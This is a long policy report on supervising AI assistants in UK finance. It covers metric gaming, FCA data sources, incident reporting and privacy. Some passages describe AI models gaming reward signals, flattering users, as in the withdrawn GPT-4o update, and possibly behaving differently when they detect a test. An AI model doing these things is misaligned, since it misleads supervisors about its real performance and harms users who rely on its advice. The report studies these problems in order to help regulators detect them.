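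Even a good trial would not show whether an assistant caused a particular user's harm. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 users of an assistant suffer some serious harm, against 2 in every 1,000 people in a comparison group without it. The assistant has added one case for every two that would have happened anyway. To identify the added cases, an investigator would need evidence about individual users, such as a message in which a patient tells the assistant that she is cancelling her appointment because of its answer.

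## How do outcome metrics get gamed?

Surveys, logs and tests become less reliable once a company stands to gain or lose from the results. A deployer that has to keep complaints below a set number can do so by making its assistant safer or by hiding the complaint form.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two researchers described the problem separately in the 1970s. One of them, Goodhart, was writing about monetary policy. Central banks had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved with the rest of the economy, and some banks set targets for those measures. The relationships then broke down, most severely for the targeted measures. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, first presented in 1975, Goodhart (1984) concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known wording, "when a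 measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and the pupils spent lessons memorising answers instead of learning the subject.

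Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once it is used as a target, and Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured can get worse. Both could happen with AI assistants. If a regulator judged them by user ratings, it would soon learn less from the ratings, and it would also push companies to make assistants that flatter users, since people tend to rate flattery highly.

### Four ways for a metric to fail

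*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes the regulator's goal from the metric used in its place. It describes four ways that pursuing the metric can fail to serve the goal, only one of which requires anyone to work against the regulator.

The simplest variant is called regressional, and it arises because every metric contains some error:

metric = goal + error

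Suppose a regulator tests 100 assistants on questions about debt and promises lighter supervision to the ten with the highest scores. Those ten will include some good assistants and some that were lucky with the questions. If quality and luck vary equally and both follow a normal curve, an assistant that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable.

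Ranking assistants by an imperfect metric usually does only mild harm, since the ten with the highest scores are still better than the rest on average. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the harm can be much worse if very large errors in the scores are more common than very large differences in quality. Among the top scorers, the assistants with higher scores can then be worse. This might happen if a few mediocre assistants had near-perfect scores because the test questions were in their training data.

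In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. For example, a regulator might find that banks that answer complaints in two weeks have more satisfied customers than banks that take eight. A bank could then achieve the best response time in the country by having an assistant reject every complaint in two seconds, without anyone investigating it.

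In the causal variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the outcome. People who read a risk warning may be less likely to take out an unsuitable loan, mainly because careful people both read warnings and avoid such loans. If the regulator makes everyone click through the warning, the share of users who have opened it rises to 100%, but unsuitable lending may hardly change.

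The adversarial variant involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which the British paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A company that hides its complaint form to meet a complaints target is also an adversarial case.

### Two ways to halve complaints

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users and harms 20,000 of them, and 40% of those harmed complain. The company receives 8,000 complaints, and the regulator tells it to halve that number.

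| What the company does | Users harmed | Share of them who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| Makes the assistant safer | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Makes complaining harder | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Makes the assistant safer and complaining easier | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |

The second and third companies report the same figure, though the third has harmed twice as many people. The fourth has done the most for its users but appears to have done nothing. A supervisor who saw only the last column would reward the third company and investigate the fourth.

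The third option is also likely to be quicker, since moving a complaint link to the bottom of a menu takes an afternoon and making the assistant safer may take months of testing. The Consumer Duty's ban on unreasonable barriers to complaining partly deals with this, but it does not bind the owner of a general-purpose chatbot.

A supervisor could tell the companies apart by asking a random sample of each company's users whether the assistant had harmed them. In samples of 5,000, about 50 of the second company's users and about 100 of the third's would have been harmed. Some of them would not know it, but this would lower the count in both surveys.

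### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, the government rated National Health Service organisations in England each year on a scale of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, and managers could lose their jobs over a poor one. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and describes how hospitals and ambulance services responded.

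Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. About a third of the services altered their records so that responses slightly over eight minutes appeared to meet the target. Response times normally tail off gradually, but one service's records had a spike at eight minutes and then a sudden drop. Investigators confirmed their suspicions by using the calls recorded at between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine, then comparing the prediction with the records (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*).

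Definitions were another weak point. Each ambulance service decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls classified this way ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues had exploited this freedom, though investigators found hard evidence of it only once. Hospitals had to move emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some complied by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

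Emergency departments also had a four-hour target. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them in time, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. In official figures for 2004/05, 96% of patients spent less than four hours in the department, but in a survey only 77% said they had. Patients misjudging their waits seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

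The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report occurred when a hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. A deployer might similarly improve its assistant's answers about loans, which the regulator measures, while its unmeasured answers about pensions get worse.

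Even so, the targets seem to have done a lot of good. By March 2003 almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. None of those three used star ratings. Bevan and Hamblin report that altered records improved an ambulance service's figures by at most 6%, while the total improvement was up to 20%. Gaming inflated the results, but abandoning the target would have removed pressure that was also getting ambulances to patients sooner.

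### Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and Southern Water

The American bank Wells Fargo used to tell investors how many products its average customer household had. The number seemed a reasonable sign of customer satisfaction, since people who like their bank tend to buy more from it. But branch staff had sales quotas that many could not meet honestly, and some opened accounts customers had not asked for. The bank later estimated that there might have been 3.5 million of these accounts between 2009 and 2016. It paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations.

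Volkswagen gamed official emissions tests by installing software in its diesel cars that detected the test from information such as speed and steering wheel position. The emissions controls worked fully during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The official test followed a fixed pattern, which made results comparable between cars but also made the test easy to detect. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the higher road emissions by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

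Water companies tested the treated wastewater from their own works on scheduled dates. Between 2010 and 2017, staff at Southern Water, a company in the south of England, sometimes made sure the works could not fail by leaving nothing to sample on the day, for example by taking wastewater elsewhere in tankers. In 2019 the regulator, Ofwat, imposed a package worth £126 million, nearly all of it as rebates to customers.

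### Training a model on the metric

An AI model can learn to exploit a metric's weaknesses without anyone intending it, whereas employees take time to find them and some refuse to exploit them. In one common form of training, a developer has the model write many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If an answer can score well for a bad reason, training will probably make that kind of answer more common. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart's law matters especially for AI because the damage depends on how strongly the metric is optimised.

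The scores often come from a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a developer relies on one too heavily. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the proxies. At first both scores rose. After a certain point, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell.

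One of their methods was to have the language model write *n* answers and let the proxy pick the best. The gold score then followed a simple curve, where *d* measures how far the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here α is how useful the proxy is at the start, and β is how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks when the proxy is used to choose from about 6 answers. By about 150 answers, it has fallen back to where it started. A supervisor who saw only the proxy score would think the 150-answer version was better.

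For example, a reward model may learn to give long answers high scores because informative answers tend to be long. Training then produces longer answers that are no more informative, an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The 2022 experiments did not cover the adversarial variant because the researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the score strategically. They warned that later models might be able to. AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

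### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the clearest public example of these problems in a consumer product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

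OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short release could affect many of them.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

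The user trial was a poor check for this fault because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the developer had just used to train the model. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and then do well in a trial that counts their ratings. The trial's good result was therefore weak evidence that the update was good for users.

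OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. The promise gives more weight to human judgement, but it works only if managers are willing to delay a product that users appear to like.

### Leaderboards and the reward for guessing

Developers also compete on public leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores or by users' votes. A company can raise its position without improving its models by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. Suppose it tests 20 equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will be, on average, about 19 points above the versions' true level.

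The version of a model that is ranked on a leaderboard may differ from the one the public gets. In April 2025 Meta announced a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, but the ranking was for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta had released to the public ranked far lower when tested on the same leaderboard.

Tests of factual knowledge have a different weakness. If a test counts only correct answers, guessing never lowers a model's score. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one guesses and gets 5 right, while the other responds "I don't know." The model that guesses scores 65 instead of 60, even though it gives 35 wrong answers.

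| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% | 30 |
| Model that admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy puts the guessing model first, though most people would rather ask the other model about their pension. The last column uses the scoring from AA-Omniscience, a test by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025). A correct answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer scores zero. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. For medical questions, a tester could subtract nine points for a wrong answer, so that guessing would raise the expected score only above 90% confidence.

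Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The invented guesser's rate would be 100%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Based on later results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic and Google can each truthfully advertise a first place, because they lead on different metrics. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score (correct answers minus wrong ones), at 67. It therefore answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) of about 57%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

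The hallucination rate would also be a bad target by itself. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that can probably answer far fewer questions correctly than the leading models and presumably declines many.

### Using several metrics

A supervisor can make gaming harder by pairing metrics that a company cannot easily improve with the same trick. Artificial Analysis does this in its overall index of AI models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a separate 5%, so a model that declines every question loses more than it gains. Bevan and Hamblin suggest checking ambulance response times against how often patients' hearts restart after a cardiac arrest. If response times improve but no more patients are revived, somebody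 should ask why. A random survey of users would provide the same kind of check on the company with 4,000 complaints.

Each additional metric costs money to collect and may have its own weaknesses. Manheim (2020) also points out in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that extra metrics do not help if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, a flattering assistant could do well on thumbs-up ratings, satisfaction surveys and the number of returning users, even though these look like separate measures. Small deployers may also find it hard to tell which of 30 metrics matters most.

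A pass mark can reduce the pressure that a ranking creates, because a company gains nothing from raising its score once it has passed. But companies tend to settle just above the mark, and those that had been doing better may let their standards slip.

### Undisclosed and changing tests

A company cannot train its model on questions it has never seen. Artificial Analysis published only 10% of its original AA-Omniscience questions, which also lets it check for memorisation by comparing scores on the public and private questions. When it launched the new version in October 2026, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If developers had been training on the public questions, we would expect higher scores on those. The average could hide one model that was trained on them, but the two sets of scores were very closely correlated, so a large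 gap for any one model is unlikely.

Test questions are hard to keep secret once they are in use. A tester usually has to send them to a model on the company's own servers, where they may remain in the logs. Manheim warns that people also work out what a secret metric contains by seeing who gets rewarded. The regulator then has to replace the questions, which makes results harder to compare over time. The new version of AA-Omniscience left out questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. A regulator could run the old and new questions together for a while to measure how much of a drop in scores comes from the change in questions.

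Secrecy can also be unfair to a company that wants to comply. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the outcomes it wants and the kinds of situation it will test, while keeping the individual questions secret. A driving test works roughly this way, since learners know what skills they need but not the exact route.

### Independent measurement and random audits

Outside measurement exposed Volkswagen and showed the gap in the hospitals' waiting times. It is also useful when nobody has cheated, because companies' own figures can change. Fortune (2026) reports that within hours of OpenAI launching GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate on its announcement page fell from 4.2% to 2%, and the previous model's rate fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the models' performance. That may well be true, but readers could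 not have checked either model's figures without repeating the tests. These rates are not comparable with Artificial Analysis's, which exclude questions a model answers correctly.

An independent tester needs access, expertise and a source of income. If the company pays the tester and can replace it, the tester has a reason to be lenient. A government may not be a neutral judge either. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the data behind the star ratings, and they suggest that ministers who wanted to announce shorter waiting times had little reason to look for gaming.

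They recommend making the timing and details of monitoring harder to predict, and compare this with speed cameras, where drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is switched on. Southern Water's staff could not have emptied the pipes for an inspector they were not expecting. Visits also give employees a chance to talk to inspectors. Research on nursing homes in the US and Australia found that inspectors got a useful tip from staff on almost every visit.

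A regulator can't audit everybody, so the penalty has to make up for the cases it misses. Suppose a company saves £2 million a year by making complaints difficult. The regulator audits 5% of companies each year and notices this kind of gaming in 80% of its audits, so the company has a 4% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed £50 million to make gaming unprofitable:

£2 million ÷ (5% × 80%) = £50 million

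If the law capped the company's fine at £10 million, the regulator would have to audit it at least one year in four. This estimate leaves out reputational damage, which can be a strong deterrent. Bevan and Hamblin argue that English ambulance services improved largely because a poor rating was public and embarrassing. Random audits also burden honest companies, and each one would cost a small deployer proportionately more.

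### Keeping supervisory metrics out of training

OpenAI's experience suggests that, as a further rule, developers should not train a model on the measure a supervisor will use to judge it. If they do, a good score may show only that the training worked. The regulator could reserve some measures, such as a user survey or a set of test conversations, and prohibit companies from training on them.

The difficulty is that a good supervisory test is also useful for making an assistant safer. If a test shows that an assistant gives dangerous advice to people in debt, the developer should fix the fault quickly, and training on the failed conversations may be the easiest way. The regulator could instead describe the fault in enough detail for the developer to write its own training examples, then check the fix with new conversations. This is slower and needs a constant supply of new tests.

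A ban on training would also be hard to enforce, because conversations from an audit could enter the training data by accident, along with millions of ordinary ones. Even a developer that obeyed the ban could try 20 versions of a model against the supervisor's test and release the one with the highest score. That score would be inflated in the same way as the one on the leaderboard. The regulator would therefore have to limit how often companies can see their results, as well as what they may do with the questions.

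## What data would a supervisor need, and how could it get them?

Outside tests cannot show a supervisor how many people have asked an assistant a question, which version of the model answered them, or whether they acted on the answer. Companies hold most of this information.

The FCA has long collected similar information from banks and insurers, and a supervisor of assistants could model its requests on the FCA's sources. The 60-year-old who moved his pension on an assistant's advice is a hard test case because he doesn't know that he gave up £750 a year for life, so he will not complain.

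### What the FCA already collects

| FCA source | What it shows | Nearest equivalent for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory returns | A firm's size, finances and lines of business | Usage by subject and user group |
| Product sales data | What individual customers bought, and on what terms | Records of what an agent did for its users |
| Complaints returns | How many people complained, and with what result | Complaints and reported answers |
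| Insurance value measures | How products work out for people who claim | Published outcome tests |
| Consumer surveys | The experience of people who never complain | Surveys of users |
| Ombudsman cases | Both sides' evidence in a dispute | Sampled conversations, though these show only one side of events |
| Information demands and expert reviews | What is happening inside one firm | Compulsory access to logs, and audits |

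Product sales data is the source most likely to reveal a loss the customer has not noticed. For example, mortgage lenders report the size and interest rate of each loan and the borrower's income, so the FCA can look for people who may have borrowed too much. If pension providers reported each transfer this way, including any guarantee the customer gave up, the man's loss would appear in the data.

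It would not appear in the complaints returns, although these are extensive. Financial firms received 1.87 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and upheld 55.5% of those they closed, according to Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m* (2026). The FCA's *Complaints data* covers more than 3,000 firms and gives separate figures for the roughly 290 that receive at least 500 complaints in six months or 1,000 in a year. The FCA's *PS25/19* (2025) replaces five existing returns with a single one, whose first reporting period starts in January 2027. Firms will also have to identify complaints that involve vulnerable customers, according to Jones's *Firms required to report complaints involving vulnerable customers under simplified FCA rules* (2025). The owner of a general-purpose chatbot often cannot reliably tell which users are vulnerable.

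The Financial Ombudsman Service examines fewer cases but in more detail. It received 53,600 complaints in a recent quarter, according to Radmore's *FOS publishes latest complaints figures*.

The value measures that helped the FCA act against GAP insurance are its closest equivalent to published outcome metrics. By the end of February each year, insurers must report how often customers claim, how many claims succeed, the average payout and the number of complaints about claims. The FCA pays closer attention to firms whose figures are repeatedly out of line. It also publishes the data so that others can use it. Which? used the 2025 figures in *Home and travel claims are insurers getting any better at paying claims* to report that insurers reject almost three in ten home insurance claims.

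But the FCA warns that insurers report accepted home claims inconsistently. One insurer might count a phone call about a leak as a rejected claim, while another might not count it at all. Before publishing the 2025 data, the regulator queried the figures of 35 firms, and about half of them submitted new ones. Companies that run AI assistants would also report inconsistently unless the regulator defined terms such as "a conversation about debt" for all of them.

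If the routine data raises concerns, the FCA can demand documents from a firm or order a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA sets the scope of the review and the firm pays. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, it ordered 31 of these reviews that year, and the firm appointed the expert in 26 of them. The 19 reviews completed during the year cost an average of £2.5 million. Costs vary widely. Three reviews in the insurance sector cost £624,784 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026).

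An expert could examine an assistant's instructions, logs and test results in far more depth than a regulatory return allows, but somebody must first suspect a problem. Employees sometimes report one. The trade association NPA reports that information from whistleblowers led the FCA to take direct action 523 times in 2025/26. In one case, concerns about a firm's leadership and its compliance with the Consumer Duty led to an expert review.

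### A data schedule for a deployed assistant

A regulator could adapt these sources into a standing list of what a deployer must record or report. The version below would suit an assistant with many users.

| Item | Purpose | Frequency | Who holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage by domain and user group | Show how many people a fault could affect | Quarterly | Deployer | Subjects overlap, and the deployer may not know users' age or health |
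| Model versions and change logs | Link a change in results to its cause | At every change | Developer and deployer | A change that looks minor can have large effects |
| Incidents and near misses | Give early warning of serious faults | Within days for incidents, monthly for near misses | Whoever finds the fault | Companies may not notice or admit them |
| Complaints and their results | Find faults that users notice, and check redress | Quarterly | Deployer | Many harmed users never complain |
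| Outcome tests by group | Compare how well the assistant serves different users | Before each release, then quarterly | Deployer or independent tester | Tests may not resemble real use |
| Sampled conversations | Check the other figures against what the assistant wrote | Quarterly, at random | Deployer | Privacy, and no view of what users did next |
| Commercial steering | Show whether payments affect recommendations | At every new deal, with quarterly totals | Deployer and its commercial partners | Influence can be indirect |
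| Actions taken for users | Establish what an agent did, and with whose permission | Recorded continuously, supplied on request | Deployer and the firm that carried out the action | Each company has only part of the record |

A supervisor would need several of these items to find the pension fault. Suppose usage figures show that 50,000 people a month ask an assistant whether to move a pension, and tests show that it fails to ask about guarantees 30% of the time. If one in 50 of the people affected has a valuable guarantee, about 300 people a month are at risk. The change log might show that the fault began in March, when the deployer shortened the assistant's instructions, and a sample of conversations from before and after the change could confirm it. The supervisor would still need records from pension providers to find out how many people moved their pensions.

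Reporting frequency matters because faults can be brief, as with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. If a similar update raised an assistant's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 10% for four days, the average for a 90-day quarter would be only 1.4%. A supervisor could easily miss that increase without the change log and daily figures.

To detect commercial steering, a supervisor would need data on fees, paid placement and any instruction to favour the deployer's own products, and on how often the assistant recommends each product. Suppose an assistant suggests a bank's pension in 12% of relevant conversations before the bank agrees to pay for referrals, and in 35% afterwards. The increase would not prove steering, because the bank may have cut its charges in the same month, but the deployer should have to explain it.

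An agent's actions need a more detailed record. The full report of the Mills Review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), recommends that agents have verifiable mandates, which set out what they may do, what limits apply, and how the user can withdraw permission. If an agent moves the man's pension, the pension provider will know when the transfer took place, and the company that owns the agent will know why the agent chose it. The two companies could attach the same reference number to their records so that an investigator can match them.

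The companies that answer to the FCA often depend on others for this information. In a 2026 Bank of England and FCA survey, 39% of the AI systems that financial firms reported were third-party implementations, up from 17% in 2022 (Business Quarter, *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative*, 2026). A bank that licenses a model would therefore need a contract that entitles it to logs and notices of changes to the model. Some firms may also have to start collecting data before they can report any. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, notes that the FCA's October paper on AI found gaps in firms' monitoring.

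Regulators have some direct powers over suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. According to Freshfields, four cloud and technology providers came under this "critical third parties" regime in July 2026. But the regime is designed to keep services running, not to find out whether they give good advice.

### Incidents and near misses

The same limitation affects the FCA's rules on reporting operational incidents. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) sets out a single regime through which firms will report incidents to the FCA and the Bank of England from 18 March 2027. The rules are mainly about disruption, so a bank might have to report that its chatbot went offline for a day but might not have to report that it gave thousands of people bad pension advice while online.

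In her October 2026 speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, suggested widening major incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes. A near miss is a fault caught before it harms anyone. The speech did not change the rules, and a regulator would still have to define "significant". For an assistant, the definition could depend on how many people received a faulty answer, how much they stood to lose, and whether the service stopped.

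Companies have good reasons to keep near misses to themselves. Russell (2026), in *The biggest obstacle to safer AI is embarrassment*, argues that admitting a mistake can have consequences far beyond the original error, and proposes aviation as a model. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than 2.3 million voluntary, confidential reports over 50 years and shares the lessons with the industry. The system encourages honesty because NASA does not regulate airlines and because pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty.

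*AI Adoption Plan* (Rees and Dhawan, 2026), written for the government by two bank executives, recommends that the financial industry set up a voluntary scheme for sharing AI incidents and near misses (Regulation Tomorrow, *HMT publishes Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, 2026). A voluntary scheme might collect more candid reports than a compulsory one, but the firms with the worst controls could choose not to join.

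Compulsory reporting has had little industry support elsewhere. *FIFAI II*, a report from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, describes a Canadian workshop in October 2025 where participants chose up to two measures that would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks. Only 4% chose mandatory incident reporting, while 52% chose legislation on AI service providers. The question was about resilience rather than harm to consumers, and people who work for financial firms may prefer new duties to fall on others.

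A regulator could require companies to report incidents, meaning faults that reached users, and keep reports of near misses confidential and free from penalties. Companies would then have a reason to describe incidents as near misses, so the rules would have to distinguish the two clearly. If a tester finds before launch that an assistant does not ask about pension guarantees, that is a near miss. Once users have received answers affected by the fault, it is an incident, even if none of them has complained.

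### What other laws let authorities see

Outside financial regulation, authorities in the EU and the US have several ways to obtain information about assistants. Most were designed for other harms.

| Law or power | What authorities can get | Would it reveal the pension fault? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Monitoring records and reports of serious incidents | Unlikely, since pension guidance is not on the high-risk list |
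| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Reports of serious incidents, and documents and model access on request | Only if the Commission looked for it |
| EU Digital Services Act | Data from the largest platforms and search engines | Possibly, if the service is covered |
| California's companion chatbot law | Yearly figures on referrals to crisis services | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Reports of critical safety incidents | No |
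| FTC orders and subpoenas | Most documents and data relevant to an inquiry | Yes, if the FTC asked the right question |

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must monitor how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone has died. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission published draft guidance on the reporting duty in 2025, and a banking trade association responded that November (GFMA, 2025). The high-risk rules have been delayed, so few reports are likely before December 2027.

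Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Commission can also demand documents from them and evaluate their models. These rules are more useful for supervising ChatGPT or Claude, but a loss of £750 a year would probably not count as a serious incident, even if the same fault affected thousands of people.

The Digital Services Act provides better access to data about everyday use. Regulators can require very large online platforms and search engines to supply the data needed to check compliance, and approved researchers can get data to study risks to society, including risks to consumer protection. A service qualifies as very large if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. However, the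 duties apply only after the Commission formally designates a service, and in late 2025 it was still assessing ChatGPT. Because OpenAI's figure is for search, it is also unclear whether the duties would cover answers the model produces without searching the web, which may be the kind the man with the pension received.

California's two laws have narrower aims. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals is hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress or if the chatbot gets better at recognising distress. The state's frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It mainly covers catastrophic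 risks, such as a developer losing control of a model, and does not cover ordinary bad advice.

The FTC can ask much broader questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm, especially to children, and how they make money from users' engagement. The agency may issue such orders to study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. In 2026 it opened an investigation into possible breaches of consumer law. CBS News (2026) reported that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

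These powers could reveal nearly everything on the data schedule, including commercial steering. But each demand produces only a snapshot, and the results can take years. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to provide data for an earlier study, and it published its report in September 2024. An assistant's model may change several times in that period. Compulsory demands are therefore better for investigating known problems than for noticing new ones, for which a supervisor needs regular reporting.

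### AI-enabled supervision

Regular reporting would produce more material than people could read. Supervision now depends largely on periodic returns and documents. Mills recommends that the FCA build an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI tools help monitor results across many firms in near real time. The FCA's AI agents would sort firms' submissions, check evidence against the rules, draft requests for information and alert supervisors to unusual patterns. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene. On Mills's autonomy spectrum, the FCA's systems could recommend and prepare actions, but could not carry them out with a human only observing.

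He also argues that this approach could reveal harms that no single firm can see, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose 40 banks use the same model, and each normally receives about 10 complaints a week about its assistant. An update to the model then increases complaints by 20%.

| | Normal weekly complaints | Typical random variation | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank | 10 | About 3 | 12 |
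| All 40 banks | 400 | About 20 | 480 |

An increase from 10 to 12 is well within normal weekly variation, so a bank would have no reason to investigate. For the 40 banks together, the increase is four times the typical variation and very unlikely to be chance. It could still have another cause, such as a news story about bank charges. The supervisor could check by comparing these banks with others that use a different model, but only if the banks report which model they use.

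The banks would also have to count complaints in the same way, and the inconsistent data on home insurance claims suggests that this would take years. Mills accepts that his model depends on firms providing timely, structured data, and recommends introducing the model in phases. Eventually, a bank's AI agents could answer questions from the FCA's agents directly. This would be quick, but if both sides used the same underlying AI model, the FCA's agents might miss the same mistakes as the bank's.

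Mills also recommends that the FCA develop its own ability to assess AI models, so that it does not have to rely on companies' assessments. This would help it interpret the data it receives. For example, if a bank reported that a new model had halved its error rate, the FCA could test the old and new models on the same questions.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A government database of people's conversations with assistants would be dangerous even if the regulator had good intentions. People might also stop asking for help if they thought an official could read their questions. Removing names is not enough, because a man's age, former employer and pension may still identify him.

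For most purposes, the supervisor does not need to hold the conversations. It could ask the deployer, for example, how often the assistant recommends a pension transfer without asking about guarantees. The deployer would run the analysis on its own servers, using a tool like Clio, and return only totals for reasonably large groups. To check that the deployer had done this honestly, a few authorised reviewers could read a small random sample in a secure room, with personal details removed. Users would still lose some privacy, but far less than if the supervisor copied the logs.

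A US court has already ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, despite the company's objections about users' privacy. A regulator's routine sample could be thousands of times smaller.

It is harder to decide how long to keep records, because deleting conversations quickly protects users, but bad pension advice may not come to light for 20 years. FCA rules require advisers to indefinitely keep their records of advice on certain pension transfers. Deployers could similarly keep long-term records of advice and actions with lasting financial consequences, and delete ordinary conversations after a few months.

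Companies also worry about trade secrets, including their instructions to models, the design of their safeguards and their commercial deals. Some of this information would help attackers as well as competitors. Financial regulators have handled confidential information for decades, and FCA staff who disclose it without permission generally commit a criminal offence. The Digital Services Act lets a company ask for changes to a request to give researchers access to data if complying would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk.

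But if all the data stayed confidential, consumer groups could not compare assistants as Which? compares insurers. A regulator could publish each large assistant's results on a few outcome tests and keep the instructions, contracts and conversations private. A company has a weaker claim to secrecy about how often its product gives people bad pension advice than about how the product works.

### Small deployers and the regulator's capacity

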